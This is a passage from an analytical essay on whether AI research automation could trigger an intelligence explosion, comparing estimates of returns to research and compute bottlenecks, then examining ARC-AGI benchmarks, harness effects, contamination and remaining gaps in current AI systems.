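With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, but the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes less time. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much research, which is more than the larger workforce can make up for, so each takes longer.

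If a company replaced thousands of researchers with millions of equally good AI systems, progress would probably become much faster at first, even if r is low. The value of r determines whether progress then keeps accelerating or slows down again.

### Why the speed can't become infinite

With r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings take only 58 months, so the model predicts infinitely good software by then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He compares it to singularities in physics, which physicists often treat as a sign that a model breaks down and that something it leaves out must take over. Chan and colleagues likewise say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, although nobody knows how far away those limits are.

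Training time could matter much sooner. In the example with r = 1.5, the seventh doubling takes three months, and a large training run can already take that long or longer. If every doubling required training a new model from scratch, the doublings couldn't get shorter. By then, software would already be 64 times as efficient as at the start, so progress could accelerate greatly before training time limited it.

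Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. He shows that, however large the improvement in each generation, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues think developers might shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but they don't know how much time either could save.

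Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. In the usual models, A grows at a rate proportional to a power of A. With a power of 1, growth is exponential, and with any higher power, A reaches infinity in a finite time. If A instead grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it might go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in equal periods. This is faster than any exponential, but A always remains finite. Ord argues that such growth seems to require an improbably exact balance only if we have already assumed that growth follows a power of A. His alternative shows that predictions of infinite growth depend partly on the chosen formula, though there is no evidence that AI progress follows his alternative.

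### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Based mainly on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
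| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The data are compatible with either progress that speeds up sharply after full automation or progress that gradually slows.

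Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last if r stayed at its present level and nothing else slowed progress. They base this figure on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over three fields of AI research. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

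This calculation uses two numbers where the simple model has one. λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any given time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, are λ/β. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research. That seems doubtful, since Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, and Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same r, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion therefore requires r to stay above 1 but doesn't depend much on λ.

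The data behind r have more serious problems. Tadepalli estimates it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at the leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli combines four measurements of efficiency, which would give very different estimates if used separately.

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
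| Running a language model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who studied improvements in training methods between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient, but changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation accounted for a factor of 2,700. The rest made training only about 2.6 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues give the transformer as an example of a change that helps much more at large scale. If past software progress depended on a growing supply of chips, the historical estimates of r are too high for a period when that supply has stopped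 growing.

Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements in later training and in scaffolds. They also count researchers without allowing for differences in ability, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace an exceptional one. More capable AI could therefore add more to research than a head count suggests.

The measures of research effort are also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in a field, which can miss useful work in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little. Tadepalli's measure of running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates involved in an intelligence explosion.

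### Experiments need chips

Researchers can have many ideas in a day, but they need chips to test them. Millions of AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for experiments. How much this would slow them down depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research depends equally on labour, L, and computation for experiments, K, then

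research output = (½L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½K^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Suppose labour (L) grows tenfold while K stays the same. If σ = 2, output rises 4.3-fold, and a hundredfold increase in labour would raise it 30-fold. If σ = 0.5, the tenfold increase raises output only 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it. As σ approaches 0, the gain from adding labour alone falls to zero.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One of their two models implied that researchers could replace computation fairly easily, and the other that they could hardly replace it at all. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if this assumption is right, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause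 an intelligence explosion.

More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve this problem. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed for an experiment. The company can use the same method to train a model that would previously have taken twice as much computation. If its experiments have to grow in proportion to the new model, each one will take as much computation as before.

Experiments may not have to grow this way. Scaling laws already let developers predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled for lack of data. That seems right, because both of Whitfill and Wu's answers depend on an assumption that their data can't test.

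Limited computing power already reduces how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, discusses a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure was about 1.6. Todd estimated that this smaller gain would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. He noted that Anthropic expected even a fourfold gain to make progress less than twice as fast.

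Todd's figures fit a simple rule in which the speed-up in progress equals the productivity gain raised to the power 0.39. A fourfold gain then makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October would make it 2.6 times as fast. That is within METR's plausible range, so a shortage of chips could explain the difference between the employees' estimate and METR's.

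A shortage of data could slow progress in a similar way. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can make more training material and check it quickly, but in biology they might have to wait for laboratory results.

### More capable or cheaper to run

Standard growth models treat all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, running more copies of a mediocre AI can't always make up for the lack of a better one. Ord similarly objects that when A measures only efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. He thinks the model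 may still be a useful lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research, while if only capability improves, the same AI workforce must cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly enough.

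The limit set by human tasks has a simple formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, then

maximum research output = output of the human researchers alone / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. With σ = 0 and 90% of tasks automated, output can rise at most tenfold, the same limit as Amdahl's law gives. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold. The 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the wider economy, so it may be quite wrong for AI research.

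Tadepalli estimates how quickly α is growing from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computation. The lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests imply that each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. This estimate is probably too high, given Naam's evidence that agents' abilities have grown more slowly in everyday research.

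Tadepalli then calculates a separate version of r for capability and efficiency. Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

| Returns to research | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain and the data come from past AI development. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Lowering the central estimate for efficiency by about 6% would put it below the threshold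 and prevent sustained acceleration in the model.

The model leaves out some important possibilities. It does not include a shortage of computation for experiments, which could prevent an acceleration that the model allows. It treats superhuman judgment about what to research only as greater efficiency at that task, although such judgment might change the direction of research altogether. It also assumes that people always do some share of the work, which rules out full automation.

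Estimates of when AI might do nearly all the work vary widely. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from time horizons to suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. In METR's *Notes* in February 2026, Thomas Kwa used an eight-parameter model to forecast 99% automation of AI research around 2032. Until AI does nearly all the work, the simple model's assumption that research grows in proportion to A doesn't hold, and a high r alone isn't enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

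### Where researchers disagree

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion is likely enough that governments should urgently prepare for one. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that AI is doing more of the research, that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are above 1, and that developers may be able to work around each possible bottleneck. The argument about bottlenecks is the weakest part of their case. They acknowledge that the evidence on computation is mixed and that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Even if some workarounds succeed, a single failure could keep the whole process slow.

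Davidson and Eth, who co-wrote the paper, had already considered the question in their 2025 report. They assumed that AI research was fully automated and asked whether software progress would then accelerate. Their range for r, from 1 to 4, favours acceleration. But this leaves out whether full automation is achievable, which may be the harder question. Davidson returned to this in July 2026 with Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks were still hard to automate.

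In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI to keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, Cunningham's team concluded that productivity gains had not met this strict test, though newer systems were probably approaching it. This is compatible with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, because a company can speed up while still depending on more chips and staff.

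Naam is more sceptical. He thinks progress has sped up, but the rate has not kept rising as it would in an intelligence explosion. Todd's article discusses an earlier chart, which a reader's comment attributes to Naam. It converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, on which Mythos Preview appears to be roughly on the existing trend. A recent acceleration would show up late in public scores, because they leave out unreleased models. A steady rate also doesn't show that r is below 1, because the simple model doesn't apply while people still do much of the research.

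All these arguments predate METR's report of 5 November 2026. Davidson and Eth wrote theirs in 2025, Cunningham and colleagues published in July 2026, Chan and colleagues and Naam followed in September, and Tadepalli's paper came out nine days before METR's report. It isn't clear whether any of them has changed position in response. The new evidence most relevant to Naam's argument is the scores of unreleased models, which favour a rate that rose again after 2025. These scores are less informative about r, because the company METR studied did not have a fixed supply of chips.

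According to Infobae, METR also saw no evidence of an important limit in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes the absence of clear bottlenecks as a reason to expect full recursive self-improvement soon, perhaps within a year on a simple extrapolation. That seems too confident, since Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and nobody outside can check it.

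AI companies have much of the information needed to narrow these disagreements. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. These figures would help researchers judge whether a company can replace chips with more AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu had to estimate from very limited data. For Tadepalli, the most important missing number is how quickly the cost of running a leading model falls when its performance stays the same.

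## Tests meant to tell general intelligence from trained skill

Much of the evidence for faster AI progress comes from benchmark scores. These can rise because a model has become better at tasks in general, or because its developers trained it heavily on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Some researchers have built tests to distinguish between these causes, but they disagree about what general intelligence is, so a result that convinces one of them may not convince another.

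### Four definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest definition in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

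Nobody can compute this sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no procedure can find K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter's definition still makes clear that progress means more reward in more environments. The sum does not depend on whether an agent learned its skills in an hour, practised for a century or had them built in.

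For François Chollet, who was a software engineer at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019, that difference is the whole point. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is harder the less a task resembles anything the system has met before. By Chollet's measure, a person who reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go after a few thousand games, instead of about five million, would be far more intelligent than AlphaGo Zero. Developers can often raise a system's skill with enough practice, but the measure divides by the amount of practice. The exact definition also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so anyone who wants to use it needs a practical substitute.

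In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on a list of human abilities from psychology to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. They scored ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. On this test, AI systems progress by filling gaps in their abilities, but the total can hide a serious gap. A system could score 90% without being able to remember anything it learned the day before.

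OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts trained skill in full, since an employer has little reason to care how much training a system needed. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra, its flagship model, on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

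GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, ranks very differently under these definitions. It looks strong by the economic standard because it was very good at programming and OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. But it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games based on Chollet's definition. By contrast, a bright ten-year-old would probably learn an unfamiliar game quickly but be unable to do most professional work.

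### From coloured grids to games without instructions

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to test intelligence as Chollet defines it. Chollet released the first version with his 2019 paper and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid contains green outlines on a black background, and the second adds yellow to every enclosed area. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

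The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Scores improved little until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That year, a method that briefly retrained a model on each task's examples reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, then scored higher.

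*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the grids but made the reasoning more complex. A task might include a small key that pairs colours with numbers of holes, and the test taker must count the holes in each larger shape and colour it to match. The ARC Prize Foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 people without special training, who took about five minutes each on average. ARC Prize (2025) reports that every task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, while language models without extended reasoning scored 0%.

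ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover by trial and error that it is a maze, what the guards do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

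The designers also changed what they measured. For each level an agent completes,

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the agent needed)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels but takes twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 6/15 × 25%, or 10%, for the game. A low score can hide a fair amount of success.

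The squaring discourages blind search, which had worked fairly well in a preview of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the winner of a 2025 preview competition as a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on a different and much smaller set of games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the test counts only actions in the game, however much computation goes into choosing them.

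### What "humans score 100%" means

To set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, with no instructions and only one try. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that the average person solves them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored about 48%. OpenAI had a reason to want a lower human figure, but the way the foundation chose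 the baseline naturally leads to one. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate.

The baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. By the April revision of the foundation's paper, the baseline had become the median player, which is easier to match, and the same model scored 0.50%. Both scores are tiny, so the change didn't affect the main finding at the time, that commercial models could hardly play these games.

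### Six months from under 1% to 62.7%

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow only briefly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that model's July results on all three versions of ARC-AGI.

| Version | Early result | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
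|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% for language models without extended reasoning (March 2025) | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At most 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% |

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol could solve open mathematical problems but not these games. It found part of the explanation in the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. After every move, ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record of moves and notes passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of that too.

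OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and summarising old material instead of deleting it (compaction). On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to about a sixth of its previous level. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that settings like these are fair because OpenAI didn't develop them for the test and offers them to every customer. He rules out a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

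ARC Prize had two harnesses ready to test Astra when it arrived in September. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant keeping its hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts.

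| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter | Cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

The model's weights are the same in every run, so the 37-point difference between the best scores comes from what the model could remember. Better memory also made the runs cheaper. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so small differences within a column mean little. The odd result that the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning may be partly chance.

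TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still a remarkable improvement for models released within a few months of each other.

The 62.7% figure is better for ranking models from different companies, but the 99.9% seems better for comparing Astra with people, since human testers remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models have understood a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected even a successful AI to need much more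 exploration than a person.

Astra's notes partly show how it managed this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of moves to make. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs for the maze game that found routes, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This suggests that it was doing more than recognising familiar patterns.

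### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra generally intelligent

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test's 55 private games are a small sample of human skills. They also have a fixed format, always respond the same way to the same action, and have a definite way to win, which is true of few problems outside games.

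Critics could complain that the foundation moves the goalposts whenever a model reaches them, though this is fairer as a complaint about the whole series than about ARC-AGI-3. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and the games were clearly simple and closed from the start. But because the foundation describes what it measures as the remaining gap between AI and people, a version of the test can show that a gap exists but not that none is left.

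TBPN Digest (2026), an unofficial summary of a technology talk show, reported in March that the foundation had begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth. In November, the testing policy on ARC Prize's website listed only three. The foundation says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Such tests would come much closer than puzzle games to measuring the abilities that matter for Good's argument.

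### How a rising score can mislead

The most familiar problem is contamination, where test items or their answers get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks used for the Darwin Gödel Machine, consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. The original fixes were online long before most current models began training. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems and could sometimes reproduce the original programmer's fix.

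In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentioned. These 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every fault properly might still score only about 84%. A model that remembered the original fixes would know the required names and could score higher. Gains near the top of the scale may therefore be better evidence of memory than of skill.

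OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. This damages the Darwin Gödel Machine's result less than it might seem, because the same frozen model, with the same memorised material, was used before and after the scaffold changed. The final score of 50% is also well below the level where the faulty tests become a serious obstacle. Errors in answer keys are common in hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

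Keeping the test items private prevents the simplest kind of contamination. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17% on a hidden set, whereas a later system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the hidden ones. To interpret such a gap, we also need to know whether the two sets are equally hard. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's April paper describes the public games as much easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April description better.

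Keeping test tasks secret doesn't stop developers from training models for them. Developers can use a loop like Absolute Zero's to train a model on puzzles in the style of the public ones. After practising on millions of these, the model would seldom meet a hidden task very different from one it had already seen. *ARC-AGI-3* says this has probably happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, though not that it had seen the private tasks.

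Practice may also explain some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize attributed the rise from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Opus 5 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this rise with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less there and was statistically tied with two models that it had beaten or would have been expected to beat. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in games with common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in games that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzle games, although his test can't identify what Anthropic used.

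Astra also came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it too may have practised on similar games. Even if it did, it still had to work out the rules of 55 hidden games, and it needed fewer actions than people to do so. But Chollet's definition divides by all of a system's experience, including its training, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions in the game. People also bring years of experience to the games, but they usually haven't practised on a million puzzles.

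Spending more on computation can also raise a score. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. A year later, ARC Prize listed three results on ARC-AGI-2: 24% at $0.20 per task for the competition winner, 37.6% at $2.20 for Opus 4.5, and 54% at $30 for a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. These were different systems, so spending doesn't explain all of the difference, but a chart without the costs would make the progress look much simpler than it was.

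Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All of Astra's runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy. Computation tends to get cheaper, so the cost is a weak objection to what Astra can do, but it matters if intelligence is defined by efficiency.

A harness built for the test can supply much of the intelligence the test is supposed to measure. The foundation demonstrated this with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three public games, and the foundation then tried it on the others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But the game with the large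 gain isn't among the three the foundation lists as used to build the harness, so the harness may have carried over to some new games and not others.

The foundation also concludes that models can read the grids well enough, because Opus 4.6 lacked only the right strategy in the game it nearly mastered. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* contradicts this, stating in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. If that is right, some of the early scores measured how well a model could picture a 64 × 64 grid from a long string of numbers, which has little to do with acquiring new skills.

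In November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI said in a press release that its program had scored 79.92 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 scientific research tasks, when given only the objective and the data. The best AI system in the benchmark's own paper had scored 51.60 under those conditions. Unizen's program contains no language model. It uses a separate mathematical model tuned for each task, and costs about 20 cents to run. The result is unofficial, and the company measured it on the public version of the tasks. If it is accurate, the program outscores every general-purpose system but has almost no general intelligence, because the hard part of each problem was solved when its model was tuned, before the test began.

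### What a discriminating test needs

A test that separates general intelligence from trained skill needs tasks that are new in kind, as well as in detail. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said that models have read so much about Pokémon that playing it well could come from recall as easily as from learning. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers checked novelty by comparing solutions. If two games each need a program of 100 lines, and a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. The designers also made the private games different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

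Limited practice is the hardest condition to meet, because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. Researchers can partly address this by focusing on models that finished training before anyone outside knew the test's format. They can also compare a model's gain on the well-known test with its gain on an obscure one, as Ning did with Witness. If a model has become better at learning in general, it should improve on both. Companies could help even more by reporting how many similar tasks they used in training, which would let researchers estimate the part of Chollet's formula that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

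Test scores should be reported alongside the cost of achieving them, including the cost of every attempt. ARC Prize does this for computation during the test, using the prices that customers pay, but the cost of training beforehand remains unknown.

A human baseline has to come from people who attempt the tasks under conditions as close as possible to the model's, and researchers should specify which people it describes. "At least two out of ten solved it", "the typical successful player" and "the average person" are all reasonable standards, but a model can meet one and not another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%, below Opus 5 but above Astra.

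Finally, nobody should build a scaffold specifically for the test. General features such as a working memory seem acceptable, and withholding them can make a model look much less capable than it is, as happened with Sol. Chollet's rule is sensible, since a feature that every customer can use for any purpose is unlikely to contain hints about hidden games. Reporting results with both harnesses, as ARC Prize now does, lets readers see how much the setup affects the results.

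Any test that meets these conditions will eventually stop meeting them. Developers can start training models for the test as soon as they know its format, and private tasks may leak a little each time a company's model attempts them over the internet. ARC Prize plans for this by releasing a new version roughly once a year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, so a year between versions may already be too long.

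## Where present systems fall short, and what that shows

A model that works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people can still be worse than a new employee at learning a job. Critics point to four main gaps in today's systems: they don't learn from their work after release, they need enormous amounts of data, they can predict events without finding the laws behind them, and they are unreliable on long or vaguely defined work. Each gap matters less if larger models have narrowed it or if a known method addresses it. Some gaps could remain without preventing AI from automating AI research.

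### Learning after deployment

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. Scale alone doesn't seem to have helped, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

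Developers mostly deal with this by giving models notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session eventually fills it. Summarising the old material frees up space but can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a method that lets its coding agent, Codex, keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. This works well for facts and decisions, but less clearly for skills, which people often can't put into words.

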